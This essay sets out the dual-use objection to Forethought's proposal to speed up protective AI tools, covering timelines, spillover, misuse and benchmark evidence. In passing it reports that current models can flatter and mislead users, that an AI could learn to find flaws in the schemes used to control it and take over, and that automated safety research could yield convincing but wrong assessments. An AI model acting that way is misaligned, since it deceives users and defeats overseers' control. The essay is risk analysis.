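# The dual-use objection to "AI Tools for Existential Security"

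## What does the paper propose, and what is the objection?

*AI Tools for Existential Security* (Forethought, 2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, urges people who work on existential risk to deliberately speed up selected AI applications. The dual-use objection is that people who build helpful AI tools also speed up AI in general, or give dangerous abilities to people who will misuse them, and so may do more harm than good. Both sides think advanced AI is dangerous, but they disagree about whether anyone can speed up its protective uses without speeding up the rest.

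Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Existential security is a state in which that risk is low and stays low. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, who work with the research group Forethought, assume that rapid AI progress is the largest source of existential risk today. They argue that AI could also provide many of the tools for dealing with that risk, if the right applications exist in time. They use "application" to mean a system that people use for some task, as distinct from the general model underneath it.

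### The tools

The authors sort the promising applications into three clusters. Epistemic applications help people see what is coming and judge it well. Forecasting is the clearest example. An AI system with a strong track record could warn governments and companies about new technologies, and rivals who trusted the same forecaster would at least share expectations. In an interview with Fin Moorhouse for Forethought's podcast, Vaintrob said that developers building such a system need time-stamped data so that they can test it on events it has not already read about in training. Obscure events, such as developments in a small city, may work better than world news, because major stories are connected to so much else the model has read.

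Coordination-enabling applications help groups reach agreements that would benefit all of them. In Vaintrob's sketch of automated negotiation, each party has an AI delegate that is given its preferences and told what it may disclose. Human negotiators get through only a few formal proposals because each draft takes so much work, and they often limit the number of parties to keep the talks manageable. The delegates could go through a huge number of drafts and bring one back for the humans to accept or reject. A related tool would let a state show that it is keeping an agreement without revealing its secrets. An AI trusted by the other state would monitor the first state's data centre, report only whether it is complying, and then provably delete everything else.

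Vaintrob called the last cluster, risk-targeted applications, "sort of a cop-out", because it covers anything that helps with a known danger, such as information security, screening for dangerous viruses, and automated research into AI safety. Safety research includes interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and AI control (preventing a model from doing damage even if its aims are bad). If AI systems take over this research early enough relative to when they take over research into making AI more capable, safety methods might keep up with the systems they apply to. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest that this could turn alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend, from a problem nobody can solve in time into one that can be solved with enough computing power.

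### Why a few months could matter

The authors accept that companies will build many of these tools anyway, and find it hard to imagine anyone bringing a key application forward by decades. The possible gain may be only weeks or months if a tool is obviously lucrative or in fashion, but they think it could reach many months or even years if the market has little reason to build it. Vaintrob's examples of badly served customers are government officials and policymakers, who will not spend much on technology.

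"AI Tools for Existential Security" argues that small gains are worth having because they can change the order in which abilities arrive. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose AI can help design a pandemic virus from month 20, but can't reliably catch such a design before a laboratory makes it until month 22. The world is exposed for two months. Bringing the screening tool forward by three months, to month 19, would prevent that exposure.

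Short delays also matter more when AI improves quickly, because a tool that lags a month behind the best models may be much worse. Vaintrob gave the example of a treaty-negotiation suite that gets its next big upgrade now instead of in a month. Moorhouse raised the worry that the next general model will make any specialised tool obsolete. Vaintrob conceded that this will often happen, but thought a boost between two generations of models could still be valuable if it came at a critical time. She also thought a better forecasting tool today might help people build the next one.

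The paper suggests four ways to get such a boost. The first is to work on data and on ways of grading performance. For example, someone who wants AI to help decision-makers avoid large mistakes could collect a dataset of known mistakes, and someone who wants to automate a research field could save working notes and conversations for future training. Benchmarks, which are standard tests of performance, help because developers compete on them and because a good automatic grader lets a system learn by practising, as DeepMind's AlphaGo did by playing Go against itself.

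Another is scaffolding, the software that developers build around a trained model (prompts, tools, workflows), along with fine-tuning and other work done after the main training run. As Vaintrob recalled, a late-2023 paper by the research group Epoch found that such work could fairly easily match the effect of a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute. Much of that gain can be specific to one task, which makes it attractive here.

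As AI does more of the research, whoever allocates computing power will increasingly decide which applications improve fastest, so "AI Tools for Existential Security" recommends winning over company leaders and governments in advance. The remaining barriers have little to do with AI. A policymaker may be unable to use an existing tool because it lacks the right privacy or security features, and a better interface or a trusted brand may then do more good than a better model.

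Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt leave out learning algorithms and, in most cases, model architectures, because improvements there are usually too general to favour one application over another. So they chose their methods partly for narrowness, and much of the later argument depends on how narrow those methods are.

"AI Tools for Existential Security" suggests that perhaps 30% of people in the existential risk field should make this work a focus now, and that more than half could reasonably do so once the applications are very important. Vaintrob called the 30% "a loose number" and guessed that it meant at least five times as many people as now. One reason for the shift is that a person who helps automate a field directs far more work than one person can do. Another is that tool-builders can work in parallel, while people in policy often compete for the same few opportunities to have influence.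 The shift could mean founding a start-up, or something as routine as documenting good examples of one's own work so that an AI system can learn from them.

### Where the idea comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "differential technological development" in *Existential Risks* (2002). He argued that bans are unreliable because somebody will probably build any feasible technology with large commercial potential, and with something like self-replicating nanobots a single breach could be fatal. But people can still influence how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order, so he proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. For example, defences against nanotechnology should come before many powers have nanotechnology weapons, and research into vaccines and sensors should stay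 ahead of the development of biological warfare agents.

Bostrom included superintelligence on his list of technologies worth getting early, because it could help with many other dangers. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, suspected that few people today would class it that way, and doubted whether the category is defined well enough to be useful. Informed people disagree about what counts as protective. A missile shield looks defensive, but a country that no longer fears retaliation may be readier to strike first. Even a vaccine can serve an attacker who denies it to the other side, though Nielsen still thinks vaccines are protective on balance. Nielsen thinks the confusion matters because funders increasingly use the label to decide what to fund.

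Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, adapt the idea for research funders and regulators. Their model is clean energy, where governments and companies advanced a low-risk substitute for a harmful technology. They recommend looking for similar substitutes, for safety technologies that modify the risky technology itself, and for defences that limit its harm from outside. Sandberg, one of the co-authors, points out in a later chapter, also called *Differential Technology Development*, that vaccines could have come before long sea voyages, and that this order would have prevented massive pandemics in the New World. Sandberg admits that the approach works less well for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are unpredictable and mix good with harm. Although AI is about as general-purpose as a technology can be, Sandberg thinks the approach plainly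 applies to it, since disaster seems likely if powerful AI arrives before methods of making it safe.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, gives a more popular version in *d/acc* (2025). The name stands for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration, which means building technologies that favour defence over attack without giving central authorities more power. The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from people in AI safety. They argued that if human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence another three, accelerating good technologies will not be enough, and somebody must also slow down the bad ones. In response, Buterin discussed legal liability for AI harms and, if that fell short, a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two.

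Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt made the opposite choice. In Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), they classify attempts to steer AI by whether they target applications or paradigms (the basic ways of building AI), and by whether they speed things up or slow them down.

| | Speed up | Slow down |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | Get protective tools sooner (the authors' choice) | Hold back uses of AI that raise risk |
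| Paradigms | Back safer designs, such as agents whose workings people can inspect | Tax or regulate riskier designs |

Of the four approaches, "AI Tools for Existential Security" favors speeding up useful applications, which it calls differential application development. It sees value in the other three, but notes that advancing a paradigm might advance AI as a whole more than advancing an application would. Slowing a technology down meets opposition from people who want it, and if one developer holds back, another may step in. Speeding up a useful tool meets less opposition and doesn't require anyone's agreement.

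That last advantage has a drawback, which Vaintrob acknowledged by mentioning the unilateralist's curse. When any one of many actors can take a step alone, a misjudgment by the most optimistic actor is enough to make it happen, even if the rest rightly hold back. Sandberg observes that the curse becomes a blessing when the step is good, since one willing funder is enough. Which of these applies to tool-builders depends on the disputed question of whether their projects do net good.

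### The objection and its three routes

Few people have published criticism of Forethought's paper itself. The strong version of the objection below is a reconstruction that combines the paper's caveats with older doubts about distinguishing protective technology from dangerous technology.

In the example with invented months, bringing the screening tool forward to month 19 closed the gap only because virus design stayed at month 20. Suppose the work on screening also improves AI's grasp of biology in general, and virus design moves forward by three months too. Design then arrives in month 17 and screening in month 19. The two exposed months return, and they start three months sooner, so vaccine makers, legislators and everyone else preparing by slower means have three months less to prepare. The benefit depends entirely on speeding up screening more than virus design. Builders can see the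 faster screening in their own product, but the faster virus design comes through other people's models, investors' decisions and unannounced uses, so builders will tend to underrate it. On this view, a project should be called "differential" only if there is evidence that it speeds up protection more than the threat, and its good purpose doesn't count as evidence.

The harm can come about through shorter timelines, through spillover or through misuse.

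Timelines are how long it will be until AI transforms the world. A successful tool can shorten them by drawing attention and money to AI in general. Some methods of promoting tools would do this almost by design. Moorhouse suggested on the podcast that starting an investment bubble around an imagined application could be a powerful method, and Vaintrob found this plausible and added conferences and prizes. Automated research can shorten timelines more directly, because a system that can plan experiments, write the code and interpret the results for a safety team can probably do much the same for a team building stronger models. The worry is therefore greatest for automated safety research, the application for which the paper makes its boldest claim. Forethought raises hype, investment and automated research in Appendix 1, and replies that for well-chosen tools the benefits can outweigh the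 lost time.

Spillover occurs when work aimed at improving one ability also improves others. It can do damage even if it doesn't make transformative AI arrive any sooner. For example, a model that learns to find software flaws so that owners can repair them has also learned something an attacker would want. The paper mentions spillover twice. Appendix 1 touches on spillover between fields of automated research, and in a footnote to the advice on benchmarks, the authors concede that training towards one measure may improve performance on other tasks.

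A tool can be misused even if it has no effect on AI progress. It works as its makers intended, but for someone they did not have in mind. A negotiating system that finds terms acceptable to every member of a coalition will also do so for conspirators. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt raise this concern in the main text, directly after their list of coordination tools. They warn, among other things, that small cliques could use some of these tools to gain and keep power. They give no such warning there about forecasting or the risk-targeted tools.

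## Would building these tools bring dangerous AI sooner?

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt spend a few hundred words in Appendix 1 on the worry that these tools would bring dangerous AI sooner. They acknowledge that people disagree about how bad shorter timelines would be, so no single answer is likely to satisfy everyone. They then treat tools differently depending on how closely they relate to the work of improving AI itself.

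A negotiation aid is far from that work and can affect timelines only indirectly. It shortens them by attracting hype and investment, but also lengthens them by employing talented people who might otherwise have worked on other kinds of AI. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect the net effect to be very small, and think the main effects of a well-chosen tool will very probably have nothing to do with timelines.

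They give no figures, and two opposing effects of unknown size may not cancel out. A better reason to expect a small effect is that there are already so many AI start-ups. In the podcast, Vaintrob recalled that 80 or 90% of a recent batch of companies at the start-up incubator Y Combinator were working on AI. One more would hardly change how investors see the field. But this argument is weaker for a proposal to move 30% of the existential risk field into this work, and weaker still for a deliberate attempt to start an investment bubble.

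Automated research is harder to defend, and Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept that it might shorten timelines significantly. In that case, they would weigh the benefit of having the tool earlier against how much better prepared the world would be if AI as a whole arrived later. They think the tool will probably be worth it in some circumstances, however much someone dislikes shorter timelines. They also expect the disadvantages of going without such tools to grow as AI applications account for more of what happens in the world.

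### The trade as a rule

Forethought gives no formula, but the comparison amounts to this:

build the tool if b > c × d

Here b is how much having the tool early reduces the risk of catastrophe, in percentage points. The project shortens timelines by d months, and one more month of preparation would have reduced the risk by c.

Suppose that c, the risk added by each month that transformative AI arrives sooner, is 0.2 percentage points (all numbers here are invented). A negotiation tool that cuts the risk by 0.1 points and brings transformative AI forward by one day would still lower the risk overall, because the lost day adds only about 0.007 points. A research tool that cuts the risk by 0.5 points but brings transformative AI forward by three months would raise the risk overall, because the lost months add 0.6 points.

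The research tool would pass if it shortened timelines by two months instead of three, because the harm would then be 0.4. Nobody can predict one project's effect on the arrival of transformative AI to within a month, and b and c are no easier to estimate. The negotiation tool has far more room for error, since it would fail only if it brought AI forward by more than two weeks. So Appendix 1 gives good grounds for thinking some tools could pass, but no way to tell which ones do. It helps least with automated safety research, where the estimated benefit and harm are both largest.

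The rule also omits misuse, which does harm even if timelines don't change. If m is the risk that misuse adds, the test becomes b > c × d + m. With the numbers above, the negotiation tool passes only if m is below about 0.093 points. Whether it passes therefore depends almost entirely on the risk from misuse, which Appendix 1 doesn't discuss.

### What is a month worth?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, offers a benchmark for c in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). He points out that other dangers continue during a delay, and uses a death rate for individuals of 0.75% a year and a 0.1% yearly risk of existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. Even if safe superintelligence would end both dangers, another year of delay is worth it if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere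 between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Carlsmith thinks this would be quite easy to achieve for some years, though maybe not for decades. The worked examples use an invented figure of 0.2 points a month, or 2.4 points a year, so they assume that time is very valuable.

A high risk doesn't by itself make delay worthwhile, because the benefit of delay depends on how fast the risk falls. Carlsmith takes this point from a 2026 analysis by Nick Bostrom, who considers only the interests of people alive today and finds that it holds even if the initial risk is 99%. Two people who both expect catastrophe can therefore disagree about these tools. Someone who thinks safety research is making good progress will highly value every month before dangerous AI arrives, while someone who thinks it has stalled may give up a few months for a tool that could restart it.

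If AI arrives sooner, extra safety work may not be able to make up for all the lost time. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued this in *A note about differential technological development* (2022), in response to AI researchers who said their work helped safety more than it advanced AI. In Soares's simplified model, making a human-level AI safe takes 1,000 person-years of research. A large workforce can do 900 of them in parallel. The other 100 consist of four problems that take 25 years each, however many people work on them. If human-level AI is 26 years away, bringing it forward by two years leaves too little time to solve those four problems, which is fatal even if the other 900 person-years of work get done in exchange.

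In this model, c depends on how much time remains. Losing two years makes no difference if 40 remain, but if 26 remain, it leaves too little time to solve a 25-year problem. But Soares's timing assumes human researchers, who may need years alone to rebuild a field's concepts, or a new generation to see past the old ones. An AI system that thinks faster than people might also solve the 25-year problems sooner. Supporters of automated safety research are betting on something like that.

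Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* (2025) gives another reason why months differ in value. It describes a possible "sweet spot" in which AI systems are capable enough to improve safety work radically but can't yet overpower humanity. Extra time in this period is especially useful because the AI systems can use it for safety work. A better research tool would make each of those months more productive, so any month the tool took away would be a greater loss. The simple rule leaves this out because it treats b and c as independent.

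Forethought's case for small gains creates a similar difficulty. If one month can decide whether virus screening arrives before virus design, losing a month of everyone else's preparations can be decisive too. If c is 2 points a month during such a period, the one day of preparation lost to the negotiation tool is worth about 0.07 points. The tool's benefit of 0.1 points is then only one and a half times the loss, rather than fifteen times. The benefit may well be larger in a critical period too, but tool-builders can't count the larger benefit without also counting the larger loss.

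### Would someone else do it anyway?

In Appendix 2, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt give further reasons why it may be hard to speed up an application. If people worried about existential risk pay for a tool, they may only displace money that the market would have supplied. Later automation may make today's work trivial to repeat, or a change in the technology may make it irrelevant, as deep learning did to older translation software. They reply that the market can take a year or two to adjust, and that builders can choose work that will be slow to automate, such as biological experiments.

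*AI Tools for Existential Security* treats these forces as limits on the good a project can do, but they also limit the harm. If a rival would soon have built the same tool, the project doesn't bring forward the tool or transformative AI by very much. This is an inference from the two appendices. If the benefit and the lost time shrink in the same proportion, the rule gives the same answer as before. For example, if both are halved for the research tool, it still fails, with a benefit of 0.25 points against a harm of 0.3. So the argument that somebody would have built the tool anyway lowers the stakes, but it can't turn a harmful project into a good one. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, an essay that demands much stronger evidence before anyone speeds up AI for the sake of safety, lists this argument among those that fall short.

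The excuse works only if the harm shrinks more than the benefit. A critic and a researcher disagreed about this in the comments on *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* (2026), the critic's post on the forum LessWrong. The post opposes efforts to speed up the abilities AI systems need for safety research, such as reasoning about messy conceptual questions. Supporters of these efforts tend to be confident that they can make real progress because AI companies neglect these abilities. When asked about the danger, some say the companies have already spent billions and found all the easy improvements. The critic finds it hard to believe both claims, because the abilities needed for safety research overlap so much with those needed to build stronger AI.

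The researcher, who works on improving models' philosophical reasoning, replied with an analogy. One of the last speakers of Ainu, an endangered language, could make a model much better at debating ethics in Ainu, even if they could do little to improve its debates in English. Similarly, an outsider can add a lot to a neglected skill while adding almost nothing to the general abilities that companies are already pursuing as hard as they can. Suppose competition reduces the research tool's benefit only from 0.5 to 0.4 points, but reduces its effect on timelines from three months to one week. The harm from shorter timelines is then about 0.05 points, well below the benefit, so the tool passes.

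This is a better defence than anything in Appendix 1, because it explains how a tool close to AI research could still have little effect on timelines. The defence depends on the improvement staying narrow, which would have to be measured. The researcher also pointed out that it doesn't cover some abilities that would help an AI system take over, such as finding flaws in the schemes people use to control it. Companies have little reason to train these abilities, and since nobody else is working on them, an outsider's contribution could be large.

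One suggestion in Appendix 2 is to demonstrate an application's value so that the market takes over the work. That would prolong the benefit, but it would also create hype, which shortens the time until dangerous AI. A general model may make the tool obsolete within months, while the investors it attracted may keep investing in AI.

### Can AI labour make up for lost time?

In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. Better AI speeds up the research that makes AI more capable, and it can also speed up safety work. Companies will use the first loop whatever anyone else does. If safety work has to rely on people while capabilities research doesn't, Carlsmith expects AI to advance beyond human control unless the world slows it down a great deal. He calls refusing to use AI for safety a kind of "reverse d/acc", since it holds back only the protective part of the economy. His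 list of uses extends well beyond alignment research to forecasting, computer security and the verification of agreements. He mentions the objections that using AI for safety could speed up AI progress or distract people from slowing it down, but only in a footnote of lesser worries.

The LessWrong critic focuses on timelines. Effective altruists used to talk of being a "force-multiplier", for instance by earning enough to pay ten charity workers instead of being one. The critic calls anything that shortens timelines a "force-minimizer", because it leaves less time for every project that AI can't speed up. AI from six months in the future wouldn't much help people trying to get bills through the US Congress, but it would greatly help the AI companies.

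This argument is strong for legislation but weaker for technical research. AI labour may well make up for lost months in a laboratory by running more experiments, but it can't make legislators trust one another faster. How much a lost month matters therefore depends partly on whether the preparation still needed is mostly technical or mostly political.

The critic also doubts the benefit. An AI that does research has to be trustworthy as well as skilled, and the critic expects trustworthiness to be harder to achieve than skill, since current systems can flatter and mislead users. The researcher in the comments answers that today's models are aligned well enough that greater skill makes them more useful, and that this will hold as long as they stay about as aligned as they are now.

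Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute, that automated research could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even if the AI isn't trying to sabotage anything. Much of alignment research consists of vague tasks that people find hard to supervise. If developers release a dangerous system because they believed such an assessment, b is negative, and the tool fails the test even if it doesn't affect timelines.

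### Slowing down instead

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt prefer speeding up good applications to slowing down dangerous ones, partly because it meets less opposition. In Appendix 5 they call this approach more cooperative and expect "pretty much everyone" to welcome faster progress on beneficial applications. Vaintrob said it would be "really sad" to give up progress in medical research for fear of engineered viruses if another technology could provide the same protection. Vaintrob also drew a comparison with climate policy, where taxes on pollution and support for clean energy both have a role but, as Vaintrob understands it, the support has had a lot of success. There may also be too little time to negotiate restrictions if AI keeps improving quickly.

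The claim about everyone is too strong, because Soares and the LessWrong critic don't welcome work that brings powerful AI closer, whatever its purpose. Speeding up a tool is cooperative towards people who want the tool, but if it also brings powerful AI sooner, it leaves people who wanted more time worse off.

In the 2026 essay, Carlsmith argues that we need to be able to slow AI development down. If humanity can survive only by restraining AI development, ruling out restraint amounts to planning to die. Automating safety research doesn't remove the problem, because the AIs doing the research would also need time. Slowing down may also be more feasible than it looks. Advanced AI depends on large numbers of chips from a very specific supply chain, which governments could control, and political attitudes could change quickly once AI starts to transform people's lives.

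Carlsmith also disputes the common assumption that every country must race whatever its rivals do. Suppose a country faces a 50% chance of human extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is rushing, the country has a strong argument for rushing too. If the rival is holding back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, which may well outweigh the benefit of winning. Both sides could then keep going slowly because neither wants to rush. Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt. The mutual restraint breaks down if one government doesn't believe in the danger and rushes regardless.

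An international regime strong enough to enforce restraint could concentrate power, and a badly designed one could give authoritarian states an advantage or provoke a backlash that leaves nobody safer. Carlsmith accepts that these dangers could sometimes outweigh the gain in safety. He wants governments to develop the ability to slow AI down, but rejects the view that safety researchers should drop technical work and campaign for restraint.

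Building protective tools and slowing dangerous AI can support each other. Better verification would make an agreement to slow down easier to enforce, and tools that reduce other risks, such as pandemics, would make the delay less dangerous. The two still compete for people to work on them. Forethought considers slowing dangerous AI part of the portfolio, but less promising and less neglected than speeding up protective tools.

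### Acting without agreement

Vaintrob thought tool-builders should be "a bit more careful" about speeding up frightening technology because they don't need anyone's permission to build. The more people who could build a tool, the more likely it is that at least one of them will underestimate the harm and go ahead, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

Suppose ten groups consider building the same research tool, and the tool would do net harm. Each group studies the question carefully and has only a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead. If the groups make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least one of them builds the tool is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. With twenty groups, it is about 88%. This can happen even when every group is careful, and a group that goes ahead will sincerely believe that its tool does more good than harm.

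Teams should treat other people's restraint as evidence. If nine competent teams have considered a tool and declined to build it, the tenth should ask what they noticed before trusting its own estimate. For dual-use research, the LessWrong critic recommends a more formal process of inviting outsiders to look for flaws in the plan, in public where that is safe, and deciding in advance how to handle dangerous findings. Either precaution loses some of the speed of acting alone. If a tool's benefits are fifteen times its harms, building it would still be worthwhile despite some error in the estimates, at least as far as timelines are concerned. If a research tool's benefits and harms are nearly equal, a small misjudgment by one team is enough to get a harmful tool built.

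## Can a helpful ability be advanced without advancing dangerous ones?

Suppose AI will gain a dangerous ability in month 12 and the safeguard against it in month 14 (these numbers are invented). A project speeds up the safeguard by four months, to month 10. If nothing else changed, the safeguard would arrive first, with two months to spare. But some of the work also helps the dangerous ability. Let r be the fraction of the speed-up that spills over, so that the danger arrives 4r months early. The safeguard then gains only 4(1 − r) months on the danger. It started two months behind, so the order flips only if

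4(1 − r) > 2

which means r must be below one half. If r is 0.25, the danger arrives in month 11, a month after the safeguard. If r is 0.75, the danger arrives in month 9 and the safeguard in month 10. The world is then exposed for one month instead of two, but the exposure starts three months sooner.

Projects that speed up the safeguard less must also have less spillover. A project that speeds up the safeguard by two and a half months reverses the order only if r is below 0.2, and one that speeds it up by less than two months can't reverse the order at all. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect speedups of only weeks or months for the most lucrative tools, so those tools have the least room for spillover.

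"AI Tools for Existential Security" has no such formula, but two of its footnotes in effect discuss r. One rules out learning algorithms and most architectures, which amounts to saying that r is close to 1 for them. The other, on benchmarks, says that the ideal metric has little spillover, but that some spillover still leaves room for a differential benefit. This is consistent with the example, where any r below one half would be low enough. The paper gives no way to tell how much spillover a given metric has.

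The paper's methods probably differ a lot in how much they advance dangerous abilities. A privacy feature that lets a ministry use an existing negotiation tool doesn't improve any model, so it advances dangerous abilities little or not at all. A benchmark with an automatic grader is riskier because developers can train on it, and a model that learns to plan carefully in treaty talks may plan carefully elsewhere. Moving computing power to a protective tool could even slow dangerous abilities, if it would otherwise have gone to dangerous research. The safest methods don't improve the models, so they can only help with tools that existing models are good enough to run.

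### Understanding and building

Lukas Finnveden's essay *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (Forethought, 2024) offers a reason to hope that r is low for a whole family of tools. Finnveden distinguishes understanding the world (forecasting, policy development, geopolitical strategy and philosophy) from building new technologies (coding, AI research, biological research and robotics). He suspects, without being confident, that it is good for AI to be better at understanding than at building, because new technologies can cause accidents or fall into the wrong hands.

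Finnveden sees four differences between engineering and understanding the world that might let people speed up one without the other. Builders usually get better feedback from reality. They can test code by running it, whereas a forecast about the next decade takes a decade to check. Builders can also make more use of precise mathematical models. Technology tends to split into specialised parts, whereas judging geopolitics requires combining messy information from many fields. Political bias is also usually a bigger problem for understanding than for engineering. Finnveden acknowledges exceptions to all four differences, but thinks they hold often enough that the two kinds of work need different methods.

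If so, the projects to back are those that help where feedback is poor. Finnveden suggests experiments on which kinds of argument lead people to the truth, and research on scalable oversight, which means helping people supervise AI work they can't easily check. Developers could also train a capable model only on old data, then test its long-range forecasts against events that have since happened. This work should help less with coding, where a program can often check the answer.

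Only some of the tools Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt want to develop fall on the understanding side of the distinction. Forecasting and AI for philosophy clearly do, but automated safety research is a kind of AI research, which Finnveden counts as building.

A commenter on LessWrong argued in 2026 that some AI abilities are advancing without others, but that the helpful ones are lagging. Developers now improve models partly by training them on problems with checkable answers, where a program grades each attempt and the training reinforces whatever worked. According to the commenter, AI is speeding up fields with quick, easy feedback, such as mathematics, coding and manipulating people, while philosophy, long-term strategy and even economics lag behind. The commenter still can't give an AI a paper from an unfamiliar field and get a trustworthy verdict on its conclusions, and sees almost no improvement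 in this. Another participant expected general reasoning to catch up, because developers are working on models' ability to monitor their own thinking. Forethought raised the same concern in an interview with the writer Wei Dai, asking whether AI's philosophical and strategic competence must lag dangerously behind its abilities in coding, mathematics and science.

Finnveden and the commenter largely agree that feedback is the cause. The dispute is over whether anyone can reverse the default order without a general advance. Today's models need far more training data than people do, and philosophy can't supply that much. In another LessWrong discussion, a reader asked whether good reasoning in such fields therefore depends on models that learn from less data. Such models would be a breakthrough for AI as a whole, and r could easily exceed 1. The post's author thought developers could instead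 pay for much more data and feedback on fuzzy reasoning, or build extensive scaffolding around existing models. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt list both methods, so their proposal depends on at least one of them being enough.

Even a method with little spillover can go wrong in these fields. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* warns that powerful methods for improving epistemic tools could bootstrap to a tool highly optimised for the wrong thing, and people might have no way to detect the error. This is most likely where answers are hard to check, which is also where Finnveden's argument for low spillover is strongest.

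### Do safety scores follow general ability?

One way to look for separation is to check whether generally stronger models also score better on safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) did this for dozens of models in *Safetywashing*. They took the models' scores on 12 standard tests of knowledge and reasoning and extracted the single factor that best explained the differences between models, which accounted for about 71% of the variation among chat models. They then calculated the correlation between each safety benchmark's ranking of the models and the ranking by this factor. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relationship.

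Scores on two common tests of alignment with human preferences were closely correlated with general ability. The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench, in which a model grades conversations, and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. A company could therefore raise its "alignment" score just by training a bigger model, and present the increase as safety progress.

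A correlation across models indicates that general progress raises the safety score, perhaps because larger models are better at everything. It doesn't show how much a project aimed at the safety score would improve anything else, so it isn't the same as r. More troubling for tool-builders, Ren and colleagues found it hard to predict which benchmarks would be independent of general ability, and there were often plausible arguments on both sides. Finnveden's four differences are a plausible argument of this kind, and they need the same sort of testing.

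Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran similar checks on safety tests for AI agents, using up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one test, R-Judge, models judge whether records of an agent's behaviour are unsafe. The correlation between R-Judge scores and MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, depended on the scoring method. It was 0.71 when catching unsafe records and clearing harmless ones had equal weight, but 0.16 when only correctly cleared harmless records counted. The second figure had been 0.85 for the first nine models tested. Someone trying to show that a tool is "differential" could therefore mislead unintentionally by choosing the convenient metric or stopping after nine models.

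*Safetywashing* treats Chatbot Arena as a test of alignment. *PropensityBench* (2025) uses the same leaderboard to measure general capability, and finds a correlation of only about 0.10 between capability and safety, which it defines as a low inclination towards dangerous behaviour. So a model's inclinations can vary almost independently of its capability. This is encouraging for people who train models to refuse harmful requests. It matters less for forecasting or negotiation tools, because they need to be capable to be useful.

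### Forecasting

Forecasting is the clearest example of an ability that aids understanding, and researchers were already reporting strong results in 2024. Finnveden's essay lists two papers from that year: *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi and colleagues) and *LLM Ensemble Prediction Capabilities Rival Human Crowd Accuracy* (Schoenegger and colleagues). The forecasting platform Metaculus was also running a series of contests only for bots.

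A forecasting bot consists of a model plus whatever its builder adds, such as news searches or a way of combining several estimates. Its accuracy alone doesn't show how much comes from these additions and how much from a better general model. To measure each contribution, someone would have to test the same additions on old and new models, and test the new models with and without the additions. If the additions account for most of the accuracy, forecasting is a good candidate for differential acceleration, because a better news search does little for virus design. If general models account for most of it, forecasting ability came along with everything else those models can do, and specialised forecasting projects neither helped nor harmed very much.

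Forecasting also drew the most direct dual-use comment on Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's paper. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that perhaps 5% of people in the existential risk field should focus on AI tools now, compared with the paper's 30%. The lower figure came mainly from a different argument: the reader expected companies to build most epistemic and coordination tools anyway, since politicians and business leaders would love better predictions. The reader thought the field should concentrate on data and feedback for automated safety and governance research.

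One of the authors replied that a tool can be worth speeding up even if the market would build it eventually, because getting it slightly sooner may matter. The author added that the reader's argument would also count against automated safety research, since whoever is winning the AI race has an obvious interest in doing it. The reader largely agreed and suggested recording top forecasters' working for use as training data, but said that better forecasting AI "seems more dual-use than some of the other AI tools". This concern is separate from the point about markets and needs its own answer. Better forecasts can help a company choose investments or a general choose when to attack, so the benefit depends on who has the forecaster.

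Forecasting could also be used in AI research, since a researcher who can predict how an experiment will turn out doesn't need to run it. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had models predict the scores of 1,173 AI experiments from a description of each experiment and the earlier results in the same project. Models have closed about half the gap between the error of a crude guess (that the last score will repeat) and the smallest error that random variation allows. Forecasting experiments may be quite a different skill from forecasting elections. But if training on one improves the other, a project to warn governments about new technologies could also make AI research cheaper.

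### Automated research

Automated safety research is the hardest case, because the people making AI safer and the people making it stronger do such similar work. Jaffe and Sherburn's main test measures how well a model designs experiments and draws conclusions from them, which is a central part of that work. The tested model decides what to try, and a separate coding agent, the same one in every run, writes and runs the code. Each of the eight open-ended tasks has a budget of 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked under the same budgets with the same coding agent.

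The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert on each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). If the expert needed 20 hours of computing time to reach a result, the model would need about nine. This efficiency has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before.

The tasks include making models resist adversarial prompts, which is safety work, and choosing data for training language models, which makes AI more capable. Both require much the same skills. Efficiency also closely tracks general ability, doubling with every 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of what models can do. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest AI companies may not be training for this skill directly, and it may be improving as a by-product of general progress.

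So it would be surprising if somebody could make AI much better at safety experiments without making it any better at others. But like *Safetywashing*, TasteVal doesn't measure r, because it compares finished models and doesn't train one for safety research to see what else improves. There is also some room for specialisation, since a model's efficiency often differs enormously between tasks.

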